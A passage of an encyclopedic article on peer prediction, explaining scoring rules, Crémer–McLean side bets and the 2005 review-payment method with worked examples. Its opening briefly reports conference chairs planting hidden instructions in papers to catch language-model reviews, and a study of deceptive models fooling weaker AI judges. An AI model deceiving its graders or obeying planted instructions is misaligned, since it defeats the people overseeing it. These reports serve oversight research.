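# Peer prediction: from side bets on correlated information to truthful reports without ground truth

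## The problem of paying for reports that cannot be checked

Peer prediction is a family of methods for paying people or machines for reports that nobody can check. Someone who wants information, such as a shop or a journal editor, asks several reporters about the same thing and sets each one's payment by comparing her report with those of the others, her peers. The payments are meant to reward each reporter most for looking carefully and telling what she saw. Peer prediction belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules that give self-interested people reason to act as the designer wants. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gave the method its name. *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (Waggoner and Chen, 2013) defined the wider problem, in which the payer has no ground truth, meaning no correct answer to compare the reports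 with.

### Where the problem arises

Miller and colleagues had in mind product reviews, such as those on eBay, where the buyer knows how a purchase went but the site does not. Writing a review takes the buyer time, while the benefit goes to later customers. A buyer with a complaint may also hold back to be nice or for fear that the seller will retaliate. The site has little to check the review against. "Quality" may have no objective measure, and where one exists, such as how often a machine breaks down, only the owners know it. In other settings, the truth becomes known too late to base payments on it, or the report affects the outcome. For example, a member of an admissions committee who can veto a candidate can always make her negative rating come true.

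Peer review has the same structure, on a scale that rules out rereading. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers in its retrospective on 2026, and its organisers concluded that human judgement alone could not find the bad ones. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) estimates that 15,899 reviews were wholly machine-written, though Emi's company sells the detector that produced the figure. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chairs of ICML, another such conference, hid instructions in each submitted paper that would lead a language model to put two chosen phrases into its review. They caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models at all. This method detects only careless copying, and the chairs expressly did not judge whether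 the reviews' verdicts were sound. Checking a verdict takes about as much effort as reviewing the paper again, a point that Emi credits to the economist Alex Imas.

Companies that buy data labels or ratings of a chatbot's answers face this problem daily. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for having an AI do the work. Buyers may not be able to detect this by reading the answers. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records from three studies, with 928 participants on the survey platform Prolific, and found that about 9% had submitted text consistent with help from AI or another person. Those participants outperformed the rest by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so a buyer who judged by apparent quality would have rated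 them among the best.

The newest case is a language model's answer to a question that no available judge can answer. Developers often have a second model grade the first model's answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) found in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* that such judges did worse than random guessing when they graded deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

### Why a flat fee buys neither effort nor honesty

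The simplest contract pays every reporter the same amount $w$ for any report. Let $c$ be the value of the time and effort a reporter spends looking at the product or reading the paper. She ends up with $w - c$ if she does the work and $w$ if she makes something up. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, concludes that effort is irrational for any $c$ above zero. A larger fee changes nothing, because she receives it either way. The news site Slashdot ran into a version of this problem when it gave users "karma" points for moderating. Miller and colleagues report that its staff sometimes saw ratings come in faster than anyone could have read the comments.

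Even if a reporter has already done the work, a fee that is the same whatever she writes gives her no monetary reason to tell the truth or to lie. Any small outside motive, such as a wish to please or a grudge, can then decide what she writes.

This argument is about incentives and does not predict that everyone will cheat. In a large sample of eBay transactions from 1999, buyers and sellers left feedback on more than half without being paid. A payer who offers a flat fee depends on that kind of goodwill and cannot tell where it is missing.

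### Signals, reports and equilibrium

A reporter's *signal* is what she privately observes or believes, such as that the meal was good or that the proof has a gap. Her *report* is what she tells the payer, whether or not it is true. A *strategy* assigns a report to every signal she might get. Examples are "report what I saw" and "always say it was good". The reporters start from a *common prior*, a probability distribution over everyone's signals, and each updates it by Bayes' rule after seeing her own signal.

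Write $S_i$ for reporter $i$'s signal, $\sigma_i$ for her strategy and $\tau_i$ for her payment, which may depend on all the reports. The strategies form a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* if, for every reporter $i$ and every signal $s$ she might receive, the report $\sigma_i(s)$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tau_i(r, \sigma_{-i}(S_{-i})) \mid S_i = s\right]$$

over all reports $r$ she could make, where the subscript $-i$ stands for everybody else. In words: given what she has seen, and given how the others turn their signals into reports, she cannot expect to earn more by reporting something else. The equilibrium is strict if every alternative would earn her less. A *truthful equilibrium* is one in which every strategy is "report what I saw".

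Under a flat fee, every combination of strategies is an equilibrium, including the truthful one, but none is strict. The designer must find payments that make the truthful equilibrium strict. Even then, honesty is the best reply when the others are honest but may be a poor one when they are not.

This setup assumes that reporters care about their payment but not about how the payer uses the information, which excludes a reviewer who wants a rival's paper rejected. It also assumes that reporters are risk-neutral, so only the expected payment matters to them.

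### Proper scoring rules

If the truth does come out later, the payer can use an older tool. Ask a forecaster for a probability $p_k$ for each possible outcome $k$, wait, and pay her $S(p, k)$ when outcome $k$ occurs. If her real beliefs are $q$, her expected payment for announcing $p$ is

$$S(p, q) = \sum_k q_k\, S(p, k).$$

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the rule *proper* if $S(q,q) \ge S(p,q)$ for every $p$ and $q$, and *strictly proper* if equality holds only when $p = q$. Under a strictly proper rule, then, the forecaster loses by announcing anything except what she believes. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play, and credit John McCarthy with the first clear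 statement of the general condition, in 1956. (Much of the recent literature flips the sign and treats the score as a penalty to keep small.)

Two rules recur in work on peer prediction:

- the logarithmic rule, $S(p,k) = \ln p_k$
- the quadratic or Brier rule, $S(p,k) = 2p_k - \sum_j p_j^2$

The proof that the logarithmic rule rewards honesty needs one fact about logarithms, that $\ln x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$. The forecaster's expected loss from announcing $p$ when she believes $q$ is

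$$\sum_k q_k \ln q_k - \sum_k q_k \ln p_k = -\sum_k q_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k} \ge -\sum_k q_k\left(\frac{p_k}{q_k} - 1\right) = \sum_k q_k - \sum_k p_k \ge 0,$$

where the sums run over the outcomes she thinks possible. On those outcomes the $q_k$ add up to 1 and the $p_k$ to at most 1, which gives the last step. The loss is zero only if $p_k = q_k$ throughout. Statisticians call this loss the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. For the quadratic rule the corresponding loss works out at $\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$, which is plainly zero only for an honest forecast. In practice the rules differ most in their extremes. Quadratic scores stay between −1 and 1, while a forecaster under the logarithmic rule who gives probability zero to something that then happens faces an infinite penalty.

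The linear score pays the forecaster $p_k$, the probability she gave to what happened. Gneiting and Raftery warn against it because it looks fair but is not proper, so she can expect to earn more by misreporting her belief. Suppose she believes that an event has probability 0.54. On average, an honest forecast earns her $0.54^2 + 0.46^2 \approx 0.50$, while claiming to be certain that the event will happen earns her 0.54.

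Lehmann advises using a proper scoring rule whenever the truth is available, because honesty is then each reporter's best strategy whatever the others do. The cases above have no outcome to score against, and the nearest substitute is another person's report about the same thing.

### A product and two raters

Miller and colleagues illustrate their method with a small example. A product is good or bad, each with probability 0.5. Each rater who tries it receives one of two signals, "high" or "low". The probability of a "high" signal is 0.85 if the product is good and 0.45 if it is bad. Given the product's type, the raters' signals are independent.

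The chance that two raters both see "high" is therefore

$$0.5 \times 0.85^2 + 0.5 \times 0.45^2 = 0.36125 + 0.10125 = 0.4625.$$

The first sees "high" and the second sees "low" with probability $0.5 \times 0.85 \times 0.15 + 0.5 \times 0.45 \times 0.55 = 0.1875$, and the reverse has the same probability. Both see "low" with probability $0.5 \times 0.15^2 + 0.5 \times 0.55^2 = 0.1625$.

| | Peer sees "high" | Peer sees "low" | Total |
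|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater sees "high"** | 0.4625 | 0.1875 | 0.65 |
| **Rater sees "low"** | 0.1875 | 0.1625 | 0.35 |
| **Total** | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1 |

The two signals are correlated because both depend on the same product. If they were independent, both would be "high" with probability $0.65^2 = 0.4225$.

Dividing each row by its total gives what a rater believes about her peer. After seeing "high" she thinks her peer saw "high" too with probability $0.4625 / 0.65 \approx 0.71$. After seeing "low" she puts that probability at $0.1875 / 0.35 \approx 0.54$. (The 2004 manuscript misprints the first of these as 0.51 where it derives the beliefs, but has the correct 0.71 in a later calculation.)

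A rater who saw "low" is fairly sure that the product is bad, because the probability that it is good has dropped from 0.5 to $0.075/0.35 \approx 0.21$. She still puts the probability that the next person will like it at 0.54, since even a bad product pleases 45% of those who try it and this one might be good.

### Why paying for agreement fails

Paying raters for matching reports, the obvious way to use a second report, can reward lying. Suppose a rater earns one dollar whenever her answer matches a peer's, and the peer is honest. A rater who saw "high" expects 71 cents if she reports "high" and 29 cents if she reports "low", so she tells the truth. A rater who saw "low" expects 46 cents if she reports "low" and 54 cents if she reports "high", so she lies. A larger payment would only increase her gain from lying.

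Honesty is therefore not an equilibrium, and the missing reports are the complaints, which readers of reviews need most. If both raters always say "high", they collect the dollar every time and the shop learns nothing.

With the 0.85 and the 0.45 held fixed, paying for agreement supports honesty when the prior probability that the product is good lies between about 0.07 and 0.34. Within this range, a rater who sees either signal expects that the peer probably saw the same one. Above it, raters who saw "low" switch to "high", and below it, raters who saw "high" switch to "low". Raters therefore have reason to hide surprising signals, which would change a reader's mind the most. Miller and colleagues give the example of an eBay seller with a spotless record. A buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so she will keep the bad experience to herself if the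 site pays for agreement.

Yet schemes of this type have worked well in practice. In the ESP Game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish introduced in 2004, two players see the same picture, type words for it separately and score when a word matches. The game has collected labels for more than a hundred million images. Waggoner and Chen call such schemes *output agreement* and explain that they elicit the correct answer according to the players' common knowledge, meaning what all of them know, know that the others know, and so on. Common knowledge is enough to label a picture of a dog, but Lehmann gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx. She doubts that her partner will, so she types "lynx", and the person who wanted the label doesn't learn the species. The two raters' common knowledge is only the prior, which favours "high" by 0.65 to 0.35, so paying them to agree elicits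 only what everyone knew before anyone had tried the product.

The rater who saw "low" expects "high" from her peer with probability 0.54, compared with 0.71 for the rater who saw "high", and a payment could use this difference. Economists first used such differences in side bets, which are payments that depend on both one's own report and what others report. The peer-prediction method later applied this idea to ratings by scoring the belief about the peer's report that each rating implies.

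## Side bets on correlated private information, 1979 to 1998

The first side bets were for auctions and public projects. A seller who knew what each bidder was willing to pay could charge exactly that. Sellers usually don't know, so the bidder keeps the difference between what the item is worth to her and what she pays. Economists call this profit an *information rent* because it comes from knowing something the seller does not. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that a seller can often take all of this rent if the bidders' private information is correlated. In theory, even a very slight correlation is typically enough, as Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2021) explain in *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction*.

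### What a signal is worth to a buyer

Suppose the two raters are now buyers. Each has tried the product, and the seller can supply both at no cost. A buyer who saw "high" would pay up to 20, and a buyer who saw "low" would pay up to 10. If the seller knew their signals, he would earn $0.65 \times 20 + 0.35 \times 10 = 16.5$ per buyer on average.

The seller cannot rely on asking each buyer what she saw and charging her accordingly, because a buyer who saw "high" would say "low" and pay 10 for something worth 20. If he charges everyone 10, every "high" buyer still keeps that gain of 10. If he charges everyone 20, he earns 13 on average, but the "low" buyers go without a product they would have bought at a lower price.

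A compromise does no better. Say he sells to anyone who announces "low" with probability $x$, for an expected price of $10x$. A "high" buyer could take that offer and gain $10x$, so he has to leave her at least as much when she is honest. His expected revenue per buyer is

$$0.65\,(20 - 10x) + 0.35\,(10x) = 13 - 3x,$$

which is highest at $x = 0$. The buyers' private information therefore costs him 3.5 per buyer compared with the 16.5.

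If the buyers' signals were independent, the seller could not gain by making one buyer's payment depend on what the other announces. Her signal would tell her nothing about the other's, so she would expect the same payment whichever signal she had seen, and a fixed price would work just as well. If the signals are correlated, a buyer with a high signal values the same bet differently from a buyer with a low signal.

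### The Crémer–McLean bet

Crémer and McLean (1985), in *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist*, gave sufficient conditions for a seller to extract the full surplus from buyers, even when one buyer's information affects what the good is worth to another. In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988), they worked out exactly when a seller of a single object can do as well as if he knew every bidder's willingness to pay, which depends on whether he can construct suitable lotteries. Kosenok and Severinov (2004), in *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, describe giving each bidder a lottery whose expected value is zero if she is honest and negative if she lies. McLean later called these lotteries "side bets".

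In the example, the seller attaches a bet to the announcement "low". The buyer wins $a$ if her peer also says "low" and loses $0.867a$ if her peer says "high". The 0.867 is the ratio of the two probabilities in the "low" row of the joint table, $0.1625/0.1875$, and it makes the bet fair for an honest buyer. Assuming that the peer is honest, a buyer who really saw "low" expects

$$0.464\,a - 0.536 \times 0.867\,a = 0.$$

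A buyer who saw "high" but announces "low" holds the same bet with different beliefs. She expects

$$0.288\,a - 0.712 \times 0.867\,a = -0.328\,a.$$

She gains 10 by lying, so $a$ must be at least 30.5. The seller can then charge 10 to a buyer who announces "low" and 20 to one who announces "high". Honesty is an equilibrium, everyone buys, and he earns the full 16.5 per buyer. He needs no bet on the announcement "high", because a "low" buyer who announced "high" would pay 20 for something worth 10 to her.

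If someone might bribe a rater to praise a bad product, the payer can attach a bet to "high" as well. The fair odds for this bet are quite different, which the flat dollar for any match ignored. A rater who announces "high" wins $b$ if her peer agrees and loses $2.467b$ if her peer does not. A rater who falsely announces "high" expects to lose $0.610b$, so the payer must set $b$ to at least 16.5 to offset a bribe of 10.

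The stakes depend on how much the two beliefs differ. Write $p$ for the probability of a "low" peer after seeing "low", and $q$ for the same probability after seeing "high". The liar's expected loss is $a(p-q)/(1-p)$, so a lie worth $g$ calls for

$$a \ge g\,\frac{1-p}{p-q}.$$

With $a = 30.5$, an honest "low" buyer whose peer says "high" pays a total of 36.4 for something worth 10 to her. If the product pleased 67% of buyers when good and 63% when bad, instead of 85% and 45%, the signals would be almost independent and $a$ would have to be about 3,690. Few economists expect to see such auctions, for two reasons. Bidders may be unable to cover large losses or unwilling to risk them, as McLean and Postlewaite (2003) note in *Informational Size and Efficient Auctions*. A seller will also rarely know bidders' beliefs precisely enough, as Gizatulina and Hellwig (2017) argue in *The Generic Possibility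 of Full Surplus Extraction*.

### Which beliefs make the bet possible

With more than two signals, it is not enough for the beliefs to differ. Let $\pi_s$ be the list of probabilities that a bidder with signal $s$ gives to the possible reports of the others. Crémer and McLean's condition, as Gizatulina and Hellwig state it, is that no $\pi_s$ is a mixture of the beliefs that go with the other signals. In symbols, there are no weights $\mu_r \ge 0$ that add up to 1 and satisfy

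$$\pi_s = \sum_{r \ne s} \mu_r\, \pi_r .$$

A picture helps. If the others' reports can take three values, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the mixtures of several beliefs fill the area between their points. The condition is that each point lies outside the area spanned by the rest. One can then draw a straight line with that point on one side and all the others on the other side, and the line supplies the bet. (Lopomo and colleagues give the standard version of the argument, with a plane in place of the line when there are more possible reports.)

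To construct the bet for signal $s$, let $K$ be the set of all mixtures of the other beliefs, let $m$ be the point of $K$ nearest to $\pi_s$, and let $w = \pi_s - m$. This difference is not zero, because $\pi_s$ lies outside $K$. For every $x$ in $K$ we have $w \cdot (x - m) \le 0$, since otherwise a small step from $m$ towards $x$ would lead closer to $\pi_s$. It follows that

$$w \cdot x \;\le\; w \cdot m \;=\; w \cdot \pi_s - |w|^2 .$$

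Now let the bet pay $z_k = w_k - w \cdot \pi_s$ when the others report $k$. Probabilities add up to 1, so a bidder with belief $\pi$ expects to receive $w \cdot \pi - w \cdot \pi_s$. This expected payment is zero for a bidder who has signal $s$, and $-|w|^2$ or less for everyone else. If nobody can gain more than $g$ by falsely announcing $s$, the seller can multiply the bet by $g/|w|^2$ to make every such lie unprofitable. In the example with two buyers, this method gives a bet on "low" with the same 0.867 odds as before.

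The condition is also necessary if the seller wants to take the whole profit whatever the bidders' values are. Suppose $\pi_s$ is a mixture of the others, with weights $\mu_r$. Then under any contract, a bidder with signal $s$ expects to pay the average, with the same weights, of what bidders with the other signals would expect to pay. To take her whole profit, the seller must set her expected payment equal to her value $v_s$. To keep the other bidders from choosing her contract, he must make each bidder with signal $r$ expect to pay at least $v_r$ under it. He can do both only if $v_s \ge \sum_r \mu_r v_r$. If her value is lower than that average, he must leave some bidder a profit.

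Kosenok and Severinov prove that the condition holds for almost every prior if there are at least three bidders and none of them has more possible signals than there are combinations of signals among the others. Ratings can easily be an exception. Suppose a product is either good or bad, raters' signals are independent given which it is, and a rater's signal can be "good", "bad" or "middling". Every rater's belief about her peers' reports is then a mixture of the distribution expected for a good product and the distribution expected for a bad one. The beliefs therefore lie on a line, with the "middling" rater's between the other two, which violates the condition. Adding more peers does not help, because the beliefs still lie on a line.

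### Learning the signal without taking the profit

A shop that pays for honest reviews can let its reviewers keep a profit. It only needs each reviewer to expect a higher payment for telling the truth than for lying. A much weaker condition on beliefs is enough for this, which Miller and colleagues call *stochastic relevance*. Any two different signals a reviewer might receive must imply different probabilities for at least one of the peer's possible reports. The resulting beliefs must be distinct, but one may be a weighted average of the others.

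Suppose a rater sees one of three signals and, depending on which, believes her peer will say "high" with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The middle belief is exactly halfway between the other two, so Crémer and McLean's condition fails. The expected value of any bet on the peer's report is linear in the rater's belief, so a bet that is worth zero at 0.5 and costs a liar 3 at 0.2 must earn a liar 3 at 0.8. A bet that is fair for a rater with the middle belief can therefore deter lying at no more than one of the other two beliefs.

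A proper scoring rule can still separate the three. Let the payer ask for the signal, work out the forecast that goes with it, and score this forecast by the quadratic rule. The expected payments are:

| What the rater saw | Announces "low" (0.2) | Announces "middling" (0.5) | Announces "high" (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.04 |
| **Middling** | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| **High** | −0.04 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

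Honesty pays best in every row. A rater who announces "middling" gets 0.50 whatever her peer says, so she isn't betting. The two outer announcements come with gambles that attract only a rater with the matching belief, so a middling rater prefers the sure payment.

The drawback is that the outer raters expect 0.68 and the middle one only 0.50. The payer can subtract 0.50 from every payment, which leaves the middle rater with an expected payment of zero, but the others still expect 0.18. If a lie could be worth as much as 10 to any of them, the payer has to multiply all the scores by about 56, and the outer raters' advantage grows to 10. Distinct beliefs are therefore enough to elicit the information if the payer accepts leaving some profit with the raters. Extracting all the profit requires the stronger condition that no belief is a mixture of the others. When there are only two signals,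 as in the running example, the two conditions coincide, because the only mixture of a single other belief is that belief itself.

The profit left over can be small. In an example by McLean and Postlewaite, three oil prospectors bid for the right to drill on a tract. Each has run a private test that gives the right answer, "high" or "low", with probability $\rho$, and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. The winner's price depends on what all three announce, so a prospector who saw "high" may want to say "low" to reduce the price. The seller pays a small reward to anyone whose announcement matches the majority's. An honest prospector is in the majority with probability $1 - \rho(1-\rho)$, and a liar with probability $3\rho(1-\rho)$. If the tests are right 90% of the time, these probabilities are 0.91 and 0.27. Accurate tests also reduce the effect of a lie, because the other two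 announcements already provide most of the information about the tract. If the tests are right only 60% of the time, the probabilities are 0.76 and 0.72, and a small reward gives hardly any reason to be honest.

### Who takes the other side of the bet

The work that led to these bets began with a budget problem. Suppose a group is deciding on a public project and asks each member what the project would be worth to her. Economists already knew a scheme in which honesty is each member's best strategy whatever the others do. It pays her the total benefit the others report, so her own gain equals the group's. But the money has to come from outside the group, and in general no version of the scheme avoids this.

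In *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1979) required only that honesty be each member's best reply when the others are honest, which allowed them to balance the budget. When the members' private information is independent, each member is paid the *expected* benefit to the others given her announcement, and the others fund this payment in equal shares. Her announcement doesn't affect her share of anyone else's payment. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet proved that a balanced scheme also exists under a weaker "compatibility condition", which allows a member's beliefs about the others to depend on her own information.

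Their next paper, *Bayesian incentive compatible beliefs* (d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, 1982), came close to the side bet three years before Crémer and McLean's first paper. It considers a zero-sum game, in which the players' winnings always add up to zero. Each player announces her private information and strictly prefers to tell the truth if the others do. If such a game exists, the designer can run it alongside the real decision and multiply the stakes until they outweigh anything a member could gain by lying about the project. Because the members bet against one another, the designer pays nothing. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet interpret the requirement as enough disagreement among the members' beliefs to make such a game worthwhile. If even one member's beliefs do not vary with her information, no such game exists.

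A side bet that rewards truthful reports using only payments between the players is impossible with two players but possible with three. *Balanced Bayesian Mechanisms* (d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet, 2004) gives a construction that, for three raters, amounts to a set of contests. Each pair competes to predict the third rater's report. Their predictions are computed from their own announcements and scored by the logarithmic rule, and the worse predictor pays the better one the difference in their scores. Suppose the first rater announces "low", which gives a probability of 0.464 that the third will say "low", and the second announces "high", which gives a probability of 0.288. If the third says "low", the second pays the first $\ln(0.464/0.288) \approx 0.48$. If the third says "high", the first pays the second $\ln(0.712/0.536) \approx 0.28$. When the first two agree, neither pays the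 other. A rater's announcement affects her own score but not her rival's in any contest she takes part in, so she does best on average by announcing her true signal.

Johnson, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1990) are credited with first using scoring rules as payments within a mechanism, adapting a method that the statistician I. J. Good had published in 1952. The method replaced the search for a separating line with a ready-made formula. Richard Zeckhauser later co-wrote the paper that gave peer prediction its name.

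In Crémer and McLean's auction, the seller takes the other side of every bet, and as Kosenok and Severinov point out, the bidders' payments do not cancel out. Miller and colleagues are misleading when they credit Crémer and McLean, as well as d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, with payments that balance the budget. If one bidder's losses were passed on to another, the second could profit from a false announcement that makes the first look like a liar. Kosenok and Severinov show that guaranteeing a balanced budget, willing participants and an efficient decision, whatever the participants' preferences, requires a further condition besides Crémer and McLean's. A shop that pays for reviews with its own money does not face this problem.

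### Many signals and repeated dealings

Crémer and McLean assumed that each bidder has a finite number of possible signals. McAfee and Reny (1992) allowed a continuum, such as any number between 0 and 1. In their scheme, as Gizatulina and Hellwig describe it, the seller offers each bidder a short menu of entry fees before the bidders play a game that will leave them with a profit, such as an ordinary auction. Each fee depends on the other bidders' information, and each bidder picks the one she expects to be cheapest. If the bidders' beliefs satisfy a continuous version of Crémer and McLean's condition, the seller can design the menu so that each bidder's lowest expected fee comes as close as he likes to her expected profit without exceeding it.

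The seller cannot always take all of a bidder's profit, and Lopomo and colleagues construct a case in which full extraction fails even with an infinite menu. They also point out that he may have to choose between taking her profit and learning her signal. Her choice from a finite menu tells him only which group of signals hers belongs to, so he can take nearly all of her profit while learning only roughly what she knows. Someone paying for reviews wants the information more than the profit, so a scoring rule, which elicits the signal and leaves the profit with the reviewer, is a better fit.

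In their 1998 overview, *Linear Inequality Methods to Enforce Partnerships under Uncertainty*, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet place their own 1979 paper and Crémer and McLean's 1985 paper in one "linear approach". The designer writes each temptation to lie as an inequality in the unknown payments, then checks whether all the inequalities have a common solution. All these schemes use payments in money, but economists later applied the method to partners who deal with each other repeatedly, where how the partners treat someone in later rounds can replace a payment today.

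Kandori and Matsushima (1998) studied repeated games in which the players have no public record of each round and see only private signals of what happened. To keep cooperating, they have to tell one another what they saw, but each may have reasons to misreport. According to Miller and colleagues, Kandori and Matsushima used a proper scoring rule to make these reports truthful, under a condition on beliefs that is the same as stochastic relevance. For two raters who have tried the same product, this condition fails only if two different signals happen to lead to exactly the same forecast of the other rater's report.

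## The peer-prediction method of 2005

In a 2005 paper in *Management Science*, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser adapted the side bet to buying reviews. They credit the underlying idea to Crémer and McLean and to d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, whose papers had treated it "in an abstract way".

Reviews are an easier case than auctions. A reviewer has already bought the product, and in the basic model she does not care what the shop does with her report. The shop only has to set payments so that she expects to earn at least slightly more by reporting honestly than by lying, and so that examining the product properly is worth her time.

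### From a rating to a forecast

The centre (the shop or website that runs the scheme) asks each rater only for her signal, which makes this a *minimal* mechanism. It assigns her a peer and uses her rating and Bayes' rule to calculate how likely the peer is to give each possible rating. It then pays her by a proper scoring rule, according to how well this forecast fits the peer's actual rating. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) describes the rater as betting on her peer's report. She chooses the bet by choosing a rating, and the centre sets the odds.

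In the running example, a "high" rating implies a 0.71 chance that the peer will say "high", and a "low" rating implies a 0.54 chance. Under the logarithmic rule the payments are:

| | Peer reports "high" | Peer reports "low" |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater reports "high"** | ln 0.71 ≈ −0.34 | ln 0.29 ≈ −1.24 |
| **Rater reports "low"** | ln 0.54 ≈ −0.62 | ln 0.46 ≈ −0.77 |

A rater who reports "low" scores higher when her peer reports "high" than when her peer also reports "low". This is because the centre scores the forecast that goes with her report, and the forecast for "low" still gives a peer's "high" report a slightly higher probability than a "low" one.

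Take the rater who saw "low", whom a flat dollar for matching reports had tempted to lie. If her peer is honest, telling the truth earns her on average

$$0.536 \times (-0.624) + 0.464 \times (-0.767) \approx -0.69,$$

and saying "high" earns her

$$0.536 \times (-0.340) + 0.464 \times (-1.243) \approx -0.76.$$

(Miller and colleagues get −0.75 for the lie because they round the probabilities first.) A rater who saw "high" expects −0.60 if she is honest and −0.67 if she says "low". Both raters therefore prefer to tell the truth, and neither has to calculate anything if she trusts the centre to do it correctly.

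### Why honesty is a strict equilibrium

The proof combines the two ideas from the previous sections, proper scoring rules and stochastic relevance. Let $g_s(k)$ be the probability that the peer's signal is $k$ given that the rater's signal is $s$. A rater who reports $a$ receives $S(g_a, k)$ when her peer reports $k$, where $S$ is any strictly proper scoring rule.

Suppose the peer is honest. A rater with signal $s$ then expects the report $k$ with probability $g_s(k)$, so reporting $a$ earns her on average

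$$\sum_k g_s(k)\, S(g_a, k) = S(g_a, g_s).$$

Because the rule is strictly proper, her expected score is highest only when the forecast $g_a$ equals her real belief $g_s$. By stochastic relevance, no other signal leads to the belief $g_s$, so only the report $a = s$ maximizes her expected score. The argument applies to every rater and every signal, so honesty is a strict equilibrium. Under the logarithmic rule, a lie lowers her expected score by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two beliefs, which in the example is about 0.07 for either lie.

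*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a work on doing economic theory with language-model agents, points out that if the peer's report is independent of the rater's signal, a constant report does at least as well as an honest one. The proof also assumes that the peer is honest. The same payments have other equilibria, in which everyone gives the same rating whatever they saw.

Most sites ask for a number of stars, so a rater cannot report her exact signal. The centre would like her to choose the rating closest to it. Miller and colleagues prove that the centre can get her to do so if products are either good or bad and higher signals are always stronger evidence of a good one. The centre divides the range of beliefs, from "certainly bad" to "certainly good", into equal intervals, one for each rating. It treats each rating as the belief at the middle of its interval and applies the quadratic rule. Under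 that rule, a forecast closer to the rater's true belief always has a higher expected score, which is not true of the logarithmic rule. Miller and colleagues left open whether a similar scheme works with more than two types of product.

### Buying effort, and what it costs

A rater who has to spend effort worth $c$ to get her signal will compare honest work with the best report she could make without looking. Let $Z_1$ be her average score if she looks and reports honestly, and $Z_0$ her average score for the best blind report. Looking gives her a better forecast of her peer, so $Z_1$ is larger than $Z_0$. Multiplying every payment by a positive number $\alpha$ leaves honesty the best report and increases the gain from looking, so the centre can choose

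$$\alpha > \frac{c}{Z_1 - Z_0}.$$

In the example, the best report she can make without looking is "high", which scores −0.656 on average, compared with −0.632 for looking and reporting honestly. The difference is only 0.024 because looking changes her report only when she sees "low", which happens 35% of the time, and then raises her average score by 0.07. If looking costs her a dollar's worth of effort, the centre must therefore multiply the scores by about 41.5 to make it worthwhile.

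Every payment is still negative, so few people would agree to take part. The centre can fix this by adding the same amount to every payment, which doesn't change the incentive to be honest or make an effort. The amount depends on how much risk the raters will accept. Adding about $27 gives each rater an average of $1, just enough to cover her effort, but she owes $24 whenever she says "high" and her peer says "low". If she must never owe anything, the centre has to add about $51.50, which raises the average payment to $25 for the same effort.

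Jurca and Faltings (2006), in *Minimum Payments that Reward Honest Reputation Feedback*, showed that much of this expense comes from using a scoring rule. They wrote the requirements for honesty as inequalities in the unknown payments, much as d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had done, and used a computer to find the cheapest payments that satisfied them. In their example, customers review a plumber. The cheapest payments that make honesty worthwhile average 7% of the price of the job, while the three best-known scoring rules cost between 17% and 22%. Scoring rules were also two to three times as expensive across 2,000 randomly generated cases.

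The same kind of calculation for the two raters, where looking is again worth a dollar, sets the payment at $8.75 if both say "high", $16.25 if both say "low" and nothing if they disagree. The average payment is $6.69. Rewarding agreement works here because a match on "low" earns almost twice as much as a match on "high", whereas it failed when every match earned the same dollar. A rater who saw "low" now expects $7.54 from honesty and $4.69 from lying. However, the centre has no simple formula for the payments and must recalculate them whenever a new report changes what people believe about the product.

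Miller and colleagues also use the multiplier $\alpha$ to encourage more careful work and to offset bribes. If a rater can test the product several times, each further test improves her expected score, so a larger $\alpha$ gives her reason to test more. A larger $\alpha$ can also outweigh what a restaurant owner's friend gains from a flattering review. But the centre uses one multiplier for both purposes, so if it sets $\alpha$ high enough to offset a bribe, raters may put in more effort than the information is worth.

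### Balancing the budget

A site that pays in points may not want the total to grow without limit, and a group of raters may have no outside funds. With at least three raters, the centre can make the payments sum to zero by giving each rater her own score minus another rater's score, which must not depend on her report.

Suppose the centre scores Ann against Bea, Bea against Cat, and Cat against Ann. Ann funds Bea's score, which depends only on Bea's and Cat's reports. Bea funds Cat's score, and Cat funds Ann's. If Ann reports "low" and the other two report "high", their scores are −0.62, −0.34 and −1.24. After the transfers, Ann has −0.28, Bea has +0.90 and Cat has −0.62, for a total of zero. None of them can change the amount she funds, so each has the same reason to be honest as before. With only two raters, each would fund a score that depends on her own report.

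The balanced scheme gives equally well-informed raters an average of zero, so it does not compensate them for their effort. A rater who knows that her signals are less accurate than the others' expects to lose. Miller and colleagues suggest either collecting a deposit in advance, so that nobody drops out after a bad result, or excluding raters who refuse to settle what they owe. The scheme is better suited to sites where raters play for points or status than to a shop that needs to attract reviewers.

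### Scoring raters in sequence

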